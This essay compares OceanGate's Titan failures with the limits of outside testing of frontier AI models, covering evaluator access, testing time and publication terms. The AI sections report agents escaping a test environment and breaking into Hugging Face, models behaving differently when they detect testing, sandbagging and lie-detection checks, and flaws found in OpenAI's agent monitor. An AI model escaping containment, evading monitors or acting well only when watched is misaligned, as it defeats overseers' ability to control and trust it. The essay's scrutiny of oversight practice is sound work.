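In 2020 OceanGate built two one-third-scale models using a new method. The two investigations report that one imploded and the other failed or nearly failed, at depths they put between 2,500 and 3,300 metres, shallower than the Titanic at about 3,800 metres. OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre. The manufacturer, Electroimpact, proposed building the full-size cylinder in five layers and hardening each before adding the next, which would reduce the wrinkles. OceanGate resisted because of the cost, and Electroimpact agreed to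 pay.

OceanGate did not build a scale model by the five-layer method, again to save money. The only hull it built that way was the one that carried passengers. Some wrinkles still formed, and workers ground them flat, cutting through some of the fibres.

A contractor calculated that the new hull would have a safety factor of 1.83 at 6,000 metres, meaning that it would fail at 1.83 times that depth. The calculation used theoretical material properties, and the contractor recommended testing real samples. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found no sign that anyone did. After the accident, the Board's laboratory cut 18 samples from a piece trimmed off the cylinder during construction. In the direction around the cylinder, the safety factor was only 1.11, below the 1.25 that OceanGate had set for itself. If the samples were typical, a laboratory could have found the weakness before the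 first dive by testing this scrap.

The finished hull passed four pressure tests in early 2021, including one to the equivalent of 4,200 metres. These tests showed that it could reach the Titanic, but not how many times it could do so. Engineers would normally run hundreds or thousands of test cycles on a new material. When the contractor asked about fatigue, the damage that builds up with repeated use, OceanGate replied that its acoustic monitoring would detect damage in real time.

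### How the monitoring system worked

Carbon fibres make a noise when they break. Titan had eight acoustic sensors glued inside its hull, and the system counted each sufficiently loud noise as a "hit". OceanGate's third director of engineering told the NTSB that 30 hits in a dive produced a yellow warning and 50 produced a red one, which required the pilot to abandon the dive. The Canadian investigators could not establish the exact thresholds.

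The system also had 16 strain gauges, which measured how much the hull changed shape under pressure. The pilot could call up their readings during a dive, but OceanGate used them mainly for analysis afterwards.

Three of Titan's eight acoustic sensors recorded nothing on the 2022 dives for which data survive. The four strain gauges in the forward dome and three of the ten on the carbon-fibre cylinder gave invalid readings. Staff could not reach most of the instruments without taking Titan apart.

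OceanGate had based the warning thresholds on the sounds of earlier hulls and models, which it had built differently. It assumed that the new hull would deteriorate gradually and noisily, as the old ones had, but it had never tested a five-layer hull to the point of failure. The acoustic counts also restarted with every dive and left out noises at the surface. An outside inspector might well have asked for evidence that the system would give Titan enough time to surface, which took about two and a half hours from the Titanic.

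### The bang of 15 July 2022

On 15 July 2022, as Titan was surfacing from a dive to the Titanic, the people inside and the crew of a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The instruments recorded a burst of noise and a sudden jump in some of the strain readings. OceanGate's customers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

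Titan made three more dives that month, two of them to the Titanic. Rush was treating each dive as a test of the hull, but the test was weak, because a hull with a 30% chance of imploding on each visit to the wreck would still survive two visits about half the time. The dives also risked people's lives to get a result that was already partly available in the strain data.

OceanGate had plotted strain and depth against time. This made dives hard to compare, because the shape of the strain curve depended on how quickly Titan went down and how long it stayed down. The NTSB plotted strain against depth, a standard way to study a material. Water pressure rises steadily with depth, so a sound hull should deform in proportion and produce a straight line. The line was straight on the day of the bang, but from the next dive onwards the plots from some gauges curved near the surface.

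The Transportation Safety Board of Canada measured this change at a gauge on top of the cylinder. The table shows how much steeper the line was at shallow depths than over the whole dive.

| Depth | 5 August 2021 | 19 July 2022, the first dive after the bang |
|---|---|---|
| 10–300 metres | 21% steeper | 98% steeper |
| 300–600 metres | 8.5% steeper | 29% steeper |

The data from the two dives looked nearly identical over the full depth, so an analyst could have missed the change even with the right kind of graph, unless they examined the shallow part closely. But the bang gave OceanGate a good reason to look closely at the data, which were already on its computers.

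A physical inspection would have been harder. Staff told investigators that ultrasound could not properly penetrate such a thick wall, and the coating hid the outside. In 2021 the director of engineering asked his contacts for a way to examine the hull without damaging it, but none had one. In 2019, however, the company had cut away part of the cabin lining to study the crack, then sent the hull back for pressure tests. It could have repeated both steps after the 2022 season.

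OceanGate's staff looked at the monitoring data after the bang, so their failure there was mainly that they misread it. The company declined to gather information when it kept diving without thoroughly inspecting the hull. It then left Titan uncovered in a car park in St. John's, Newfoundland, where water inside the carbon fibre could have frozen and expanded. In 2023 it towed the submersible through open ocean to the wreck site, although in earlier years a ship had carried it on deck. Titan did not go below 10 metres that year until the fatal dive. OceanGate could have sent it down empty beforehand, as it had done with the first hull in the Bahamas.

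### What a closer look might have changed

The NTSB concluded that the bang was probably a delamination and that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service at once. Since the hull survived two more full-depth dives, the NTSB inferred that it had suffered further damage before June 2023, perhaps from winter storage or towing, after which the layers buckled.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada was more cautious about the bang. It said nobody can determine whether the event caused the odd readings, because OceanGate never inspected the hull thoroughly. It put more weight on the damage that each dive added to an understrength cylinder. On either account, the hull was unfit for more trips to the Titanic, and a competent analysis of the data could have revealed the danger. OceanGate had eleven months to act, far longer than the days NASA's engineers had to save Columbia's crew.

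It is less clear whether the monitoring system gave any warning on the last dive. About five seconds before the hull failed, the support ship received a message that Titan had dropped two weights. Dropping weights can begin an emergency ascent, but it was also the normal way to slow down near the bottom. The US investigators treated the drop as routine at that depth, while the Canadian investigators noted that OceanGate's procedures called for dropping weights closer to the seabed. The implosion destroyed the data that might have shown whether there was a warning.

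### One person's authority

Unlike the request for pictures at NASA, which got lost between departments, the requests at OceanGate reached the top of the company, where Rush could refuse them all. He oversaw its finances, engineering and operations, and was usually free to overrule the specialists in each. He was also one of its two trained pilots at the time of the accident.

The two most senior people known to have objected to using the first hull both lost their jobs. A third employee, a technician who had served in the Coast Guard, questioned whether OceanGate could legally take paying customers. He recalled Rush answering that if the Coast Guard became a problem, he would "buy himself a congressman". The technician resigned. Employee silence was therefore not the main problem in those years, though the dismissals and the lawsuit gave everyone who remained a reason to keep quiet. The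 first director of engineering said Rush "wouldn't hire anybody that disagreed with him".

But some employees who worked on the last expedition said that safety was a priority, and one said that the company encouraged staff to report anything unsafe. These accounts may be compatible with those of OceanGate's critics. The staff who praised its safety thought the biggest hazard was ferrying people by small boat to and from the towed platform that carried Titan, while the critics said that managers ignored concerns about the submersible's design. A company can welcome reports about the first kind of danger, which is cheap to address, and resist reports that might ground its only product.

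By 2023 OceanGate had also lost much of the expertise it needed to challenge Rush. Its third director of engineering was a software engineer, and when he left, another software engineer became the most senior person in the department.

The US Coast Guard found that Rush had ignored safety warnings, according to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO*. He dived in the submersible himself, so he presumably believed the hull would hold and was not simply trading other people's safety for money. Money and time still influenced which tests he paid for, and nobody in the company could require him to check his belief before he took passengers.

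### How Titan avoided inspection

Since late 1993, US law has classed any submersible of less than 100 tons that carries at least one paying passenger as a small passenger vessel, which needs a Coast Guard inspection. The Coast Guard concluded that this law covered Titan. OceanGate never applied for an inspection. It called its customers "mission specialists" and gave them small jobs, and it called Titan "experimental", a category that neither the Coast Guard nor the classification societies had for such vessels.

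The Coast Guard's rules for submersibles were poor. It had adapted its inspection standards from those for surface ships. Its guidance on submersibles dated from July 1993 and was voluntary. It still treated a vessel carrying six or fewer passengers as exempt, although the law changed five months after it was issued. According to the NTSB, a former Coast Guard captain recalled discussing certification of Antipodes with OceanGate, but the terms that made certification unworkable included a recommended depth limit of 45 metres. That was a fair complaint for a company that wanted to reach the Titanic.

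OceanGate also began registering the first Titan in the Bahamas in August 2019, but the authorities there required submersibles to be classed, and the company did not continue. Titan was never registered in any country. The Titanic lies outside Canada's exclusive economic zone, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, had only voluntary guidelines for passenger submersibles.

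Transport Canada, the government department responsible for marine safety, knew that Titan was operating from St. John's but did not know that it was unregistered. Another department had been dealing with OceanGate since 2019, but Transport Canada had no system for collecting information from such dealings. OceanGate could avoid an inspection largely by not requesting one. An official from the investigation told The Canadian Press (2026) that small vessels in Canada often escape attention and that some are never inspected.

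The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced 17 recommendations, including closer coordination between agencies. The NTSB asked the Coast Guard to convene experts to study current submersible use, to write binding rules based on the results, and to press the IMO to make its guidelines mandatory. Neubauer also called for "clear options" for operators trying new ideas that existing rules do not cover, according to the BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report*. These would address the more reasonable part of OceanGate's complaint about classification.

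In April 2026 Transport Canada published requirements for passenger submersibles in a bulletin that it cannot enforce. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended making the IMO's guidelines compulsory for every crewed submersible that is registered in Canada, dives in Canadian waters or uses a Canadian support ship. Titan's owner had not registered it in any country, but the last condition would have covered it because its support ship was Canadian.

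## AI models before release: short tests, limited access and models not submitted

OceanGate did not let any classification society examine Titan. Several leading AI developers invite outsiders to test their models, but the developers usually choose who tests, what the testers can use and how long they have. In early 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined a new model before its release but declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. That September, the British government's testing institute got no access to another new model before its release.

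### What the developer already knows

The model Apollo examined was Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model from the American company Anthropic. Such models learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Anthropic had tested the model at length, and its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and the tests, runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic's staff tested snapshots from several stages of training, including versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. They also searched 1,000 test transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. Anthropic ran every evaluation itself except those it credits to outside testers.

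NASA's managers turned down the only clear view of Columbia's wing. A developer that turns away outside testers, by contrast, still has its own results, but it gives up the testers' methods and an independent second opinion.

Outside review is most useful where the developer has to rely on judgement. One of Anthropic's safety thresholds for Opus 4.6 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out. Anthropic decided, mainly from a survey of 16 of its own technical staff, that the model fell short of the threshold, and called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also wrote a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed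 that report in March, after the model had gone on sale.

### What each kind of access makes possible

Access means whatever an outside evaluator is allowed to use, including the model, its internals, documents, staff and time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access to the model itself into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels.

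With black-box access, evaluators can send the model requests and read its replies, sometimes along with its written reasoning. One successful attempt can show that a model can do something dangerous, but it is much harder to show that it never will. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, an evaluator who runs 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to run about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

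Evaluators also need the safeguards switched off. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters called classifiers block others. Evaluators who see only a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or would reveal it to someone who got past the safeguards. They can find out by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Charnock and colleagues still count access to this version as black-box access, because the evaluator sees nothing inside the model.

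Grey-box access also lets an evaluator see some of the model's internals. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, and an evaluator who can see these probabilities can measure how likely a rare reply is without waiting for it to appear. This works best when the evaluator can specify the reply in advance. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or further training on the evaluator's own data. An evaluator needs this to find out what a user could get the model to do by retraining it.

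White-box access lets evaluators read and change a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They may need this to find out whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. In an experiment of this kind on Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers recorded the activations for pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other an ordinary situation. They subtracted one set from the other to get a pattern associated with being tested, then suppressed that pattern while running the model through automated tests of its behaviour.

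They tried four such patterns. Suppressing one moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. The result is ambiguous because, as Anthropic points out, noticing that a request looks like a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. But outsiders who could only send prompts could not have run the experiment.

Checking whether a developer's claims match its internal results requires documents. A company might, for example, report only the scores its model got with safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it could become. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Such an assurance is useful, but METR would have needed the internal results to verify it.

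More time helps evaluators tell whether a low score reflects the model or a faulty test. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build the software a model needs to attempt long tasks, or rerun tests that failed, though they can look for obvious problems with tests they already have.

### How far more queries can replace deeper access

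Deeper access helps with some questions more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how much of a model it could see and how many queries it could make.

One task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor improved the estimate much more than access to the model's internals did, which makes sense because that difference depends only on the model's outputs.

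In another task, the auditor had to detect when the developer cheated by reporting the model's response to a different query from the one the auditor had sent. A score of 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect detection. Auditors that saw only the model's final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5 however many queries they made, and those that saw more of the model's internals scored higher. The models in these two tasks were small and artificial, so the results are better evidence about these kinds of questions than about any commercial AI system.

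The researchers also tested lie detection on four real language models. An auditor trained on 3,000 transcripts without internal activations scored 0.90 on average. An auditor with activations from one layer of the model scored 0.92 after training on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 after training on 3,000. Auditors with the fullest access and most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds.

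A developer that will not share a model's internals could therefore compensate by allowing evaluators more queries, but only for some questions. White-box access does not guarantee a right answer either, particularly if a model deceives people in ways the evaluators did not expect.

### How much access developers give

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared outside testing at eight developers in its AI Safety Index. The comparison covered models released in 2025 and relied on company documents and developers' survey answers.

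| Developer | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous period | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helpful-only model without filters | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Needs approval if the tests took place before release |
| Google DeepMind | Model with safety filters off | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Company staff write up the results internally |
| xAI | Helpful-only model without filters | More than 5 weeks | After company review |
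| Z.ai | Helpful-only model without filters | Not stated | Free to publish after release |
| Anthropic | Queries to early snapshots | Not stated | After company review |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The table probably overstates what the other developers usually gave evaluators, because it lists the most that any evaluator received. Even so, every entry under "deepest access" is black-box access.

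Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, so outsiders cannot judge how independent those evaluators were. OpenAI told the institute that external testers finished testing GPT-5 only after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff. Tests before public release can therefore come too late to prevent harm from a model's use inside the company.

The recorded testing periods are mostly short. The table below draws on a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The writer, miclchen, compiled the list with the help of Opus 4.6, spot-checked it and advises readers to check the original documents.

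| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
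| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Other documents support several of these figures. Anthropic's system card confirms that the American centre spent a week testing Opus 4.6's knowledge of biology. Charnock and colleagues also report less than a week for Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's survey answer is consistent with three weeks for GPT-5. miclchen attributes the figure of three working days for Opus 4.6 to the system card.

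The table leaves out models whose developers disclosed no testing period, so it may not represent the industry. Under a code of practice that the European Union published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that may have met that standard. METR received it four weeks before release, but it is unclear whether METR kept access throughout.

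Apollo received one snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on the 26th, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. Apollo expected the experiments to take significant time, according to the system card, and so "decided to not provide any formal assessment".

Apollo was right not to certify a model it had not had time to examine, and Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had declined. But the unfinished test did not delay the release, so Anthropic did not need a completed assessment from Apollo before going ahead. Anthropic had other evidence, from its own tests and from two governments' testers, and nobody can say whether Apollo's experiments would have changed its decision to release the model.

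### The models that the UK institute did not receive

In October 2025 a British minister told Parliament that the UK AI Security Institute tested models only when developers agreed, and that it had tested more than 30 since November 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The institute had worked with Anthropic on several models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a step up from earlier models at cyber-attacks.

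On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards and is available only to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the UK institute, although comparable American organisations had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a later letter to a parliamentary committee in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

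The letter supports the report that the institute was left out, but it doesn't show why. Anthropic had given no public reason. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, UK officials saw the decision as falling into line with the Trump administration, though TNW had not independently verified the FT's report. The British government said that the institute was still working with Anthropic. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that neither side had disclosed whether the institute would get Mythos 5.1 later.

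On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier (most capable) model. ITPro asked both companies for confirmation but had not received a reply.

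If Politico is right, the companies complied with a government request, which is different from deciding on their own to keep outsiders away or obeying a legal order. Anthropic had reason to take such a request seriously, because in June the United States had temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. ITPro reported that, to end the dispute, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access.

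It is less clear whether the official was describing a settled policy. Only weeks earlier, the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. That test is compatible with a rule that Americans go first if American testers had already seen Astra. Such a rule might also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1, but nobody at Anthropic had publicly said so.

Anthropic and the American organisations did test the models, so the UK institute's absence matters to the extent that its testers would have found something the others missed. Those testers had relevant experience, as they had recently reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. They could still test the public version of Opus 5.5 after its release, though by then customers would be using it and the safeguards would be on. They could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, because only approved partners could use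 it.

### The developers' reasons, and what could answer them

Developers have legitimate security concerns about outside access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees a model's output probabilities may work out parts of its design, and that one with white-box access might reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators who test the safety filters learn how to get past them, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

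Developers can keep the model on their computers and let evaluators run permitted operations through an interface. They can also add temporary accounts, logs of everything the evaluators do, and secure rooms where evaluators can read documents on site. Other industries already use such measures. Having evaluators work inside the companies, an arrangement that OpenAI and Anthropic took up in September 2026, would also avoid sending the model elsewhere.

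An interface protects better against theft of the model than against leaks about its design, because evaluators can infer parts of the design from the probabilities the interface returns. More advanced tools would let evaluators run calculations on secret material without seeing it, but Charnock and colleagues write that these tools need to become more efficient and easier to use. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, lists secure access for independent evaluators among the problems that need more work (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

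Security is a much better reason for withholding a model's internals than for limiting testing to three working days. Evaluators with black-box access for a month see the same kinds of information as those who have it for a week. Longer tests take more of the developer's staff time, because someone has to supervise the evaluators and answer their questions. A dedicated contact person and standard terms would reduce the time needed.

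Release dates are harder to accommodate. A developer that waits 20 business days may lose customers to a competitor, and it may keep changing the model during the wait. Evaluators who start early test a version that nobody will use, but waiting for the final version leaves them little time. OpenAI partly addressed this by giving outside testers both early versions of GPT-5 and the final release candidates. Evaluators can then develop their tests on an early version and repeat the most important ones on the final model.

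Faster tests would still leave developers with a lot of control over the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually negotiate individual contracts with evaluators and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. It proposes four levels of assurance for audits of whole companies, which would cover records, staff interviews and security as well as models. It places the best current practice at the lowest level and describes the top two, where auditors would take much less on trust, as not yet feasible.

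In 2024, researchers who had not been invited to test models complained that developers could ban their accounts for doing so. Some proposed a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. That dispute mostly concerned models already on sale. OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish independent tests of its released models without prior approval. But in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours for researchers who follow established good practice. A safe harbour protects people who already have access to a model, so it would not help uninvited researchers test one like Mythos 5.1.

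### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest towards making evaluation compulsory. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, with extra time for models already on the market. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Article 92 also lets the Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it, through independent experts if necessary, but the Act does not require it to test every model before release.

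The duty to bring in outside evaluators comes from the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models unless they have already shown that a model is as safe as an earlier one, or cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. The code's examples of adequate access include access to activations and to versions with the fewest safeguards, but it gives developers some discretion over what is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a very large jump in abilities might call for white-box access.

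California's SB 53, which has applied to the largest AI developers since 1 January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents but gives outside evaluators no right to test a model before release. Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues write that the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Three outside researchers investigated it at OpenAI's offices for six days, answering seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

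## OpenAI and Anthropic, September to December 2026: terms for evaluators working inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access an employee has. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through its training and question the staff who train it, instead of testing a nearly finished product for a week. The promises left most of the terms open, and the companies and evaluators spent the autumn negotiating them. By December Apollo's head of research was publicly complaining that OpenAI had interpreted his organisation's task too narrowly.

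### The investigation at OpenAI's offices

That summer, OpenAI had already let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days at its offices. After they pointed out gaps in the data, Reuters reported, the work grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Under the original plan, they would have had to write their report without those transcripts.

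There was also far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to the magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong.

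Before METR published its own investigation, it had set out what a full one would need. It wanted investigators to establish how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances, and what in their training had led to the behaviour. To do this, outsiders would have to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. At OpenAI, the researchers could read what the agents had done and written, but they could not query the main model, so they could not test an explanation by rerunning the model under changed conditions.

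OpenAI redacted the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also disclosed that they had worried the report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Evaluators who work by invitation may soften a report even if nobody asks them to.

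During the same weeks OpenAI was trying out a longer arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had a researcher testing the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their company devices never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI said it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards.

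The publication terms were much stricter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. In June, METR (2026) had also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its evaluation of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can therefore show evaluators a lot and still control what everyone else learns from them.

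### The September promises

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in which he called on AI companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. He said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this commitment with "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

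Employee-like access could mean several things, because employees in different jobs see different systems. The most useful part for an investigator is probably the freedom to ask follow-up questions without getting them approved first, for example by messaging the person who wrote a piece of code.

Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". It also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing began, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information. These conditions were reasonable, but they made the value of the promise depend on later contracts.

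Evaluators published their own conditions that month in a letter asking for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the one-page accord did not explain how to carry it out.

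### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In the same month, OpenAI's security team asked three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside AI safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the security officers saw that some of the three had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

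OpenAI said it had dismissed the three researchers for violating "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and not for raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this and said OpenAI had never told them in writing what information they had supposedly mishandled. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, in the newsletter thezvi, reports that the researchers believed the stated reasons were a pretext for punishing their safety advocacy, and that OpenAI said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

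Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Someone deliberately breaking the rules might use disappearing messages, but people also use them for ordinary privacy. All three of the people dismissed had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which makes the dismissals more worrying for anyone still at OpenAI who has to decide how freely to talk to an evaluator.

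The designs are trade secrets, but they also affect safety. OpenAI's reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs that a model is planning something it should not. The three researchers had warned colleagues that new designs might make models more capable but harder to understand or control. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out independent oversight. A spokeswoman replied that the company would soon announce new work with outside organisations, which it did in November.

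### The October talks over publication

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies worried that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would carry information to competitors. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators work. Another would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

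Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

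Neither reply is a full denial. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI did not say who would decide what was confidential. Its answer also doesn't match the terms of the summer pilot, under which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI may have changed its practice by October, and the two non-profits said they expected more openness in future.

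The concern about leaks was legitimate, but another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If the company alone decides what counts as crucial intellectual property, it can remove an unwelcome finding while sincerely believing that it is protecting a secret. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy under President Biden, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

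### What Anthropic agreed

By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently moved. A week later the company announced an agreement with METR, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. (Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend.)

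Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stayed off limits. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, though it could require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR could publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

The exclusion of model architecture covers the subject that OpenAI suspected its three researchers of discussing. It reduces the risk of a leak, which matters because METR works with both companies. But METR will find it harder to judge whether a new design makes a model's reasoning more difficult to monitor.

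Other evaluators have weaker terms at Anthropic, which is sorting them into three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator may publicly challenge |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

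So far, only METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. Giving an unfamiliar evaluator limited access at first is sensible, but if the company decides whether to expand that access after reading the evaluator's report, the evaluator has a reason to please the company.

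The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, not METR. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and its planned work includes testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and checking whether they behave as intended. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, it had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic is paying for Faculty's work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies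 they assess. Payment alone is a fairly weak objection, since companies also pay their financial auditors. The business group is a bigger problem, because Accenture could lose other income if Faculty's findings upset Anthropic.

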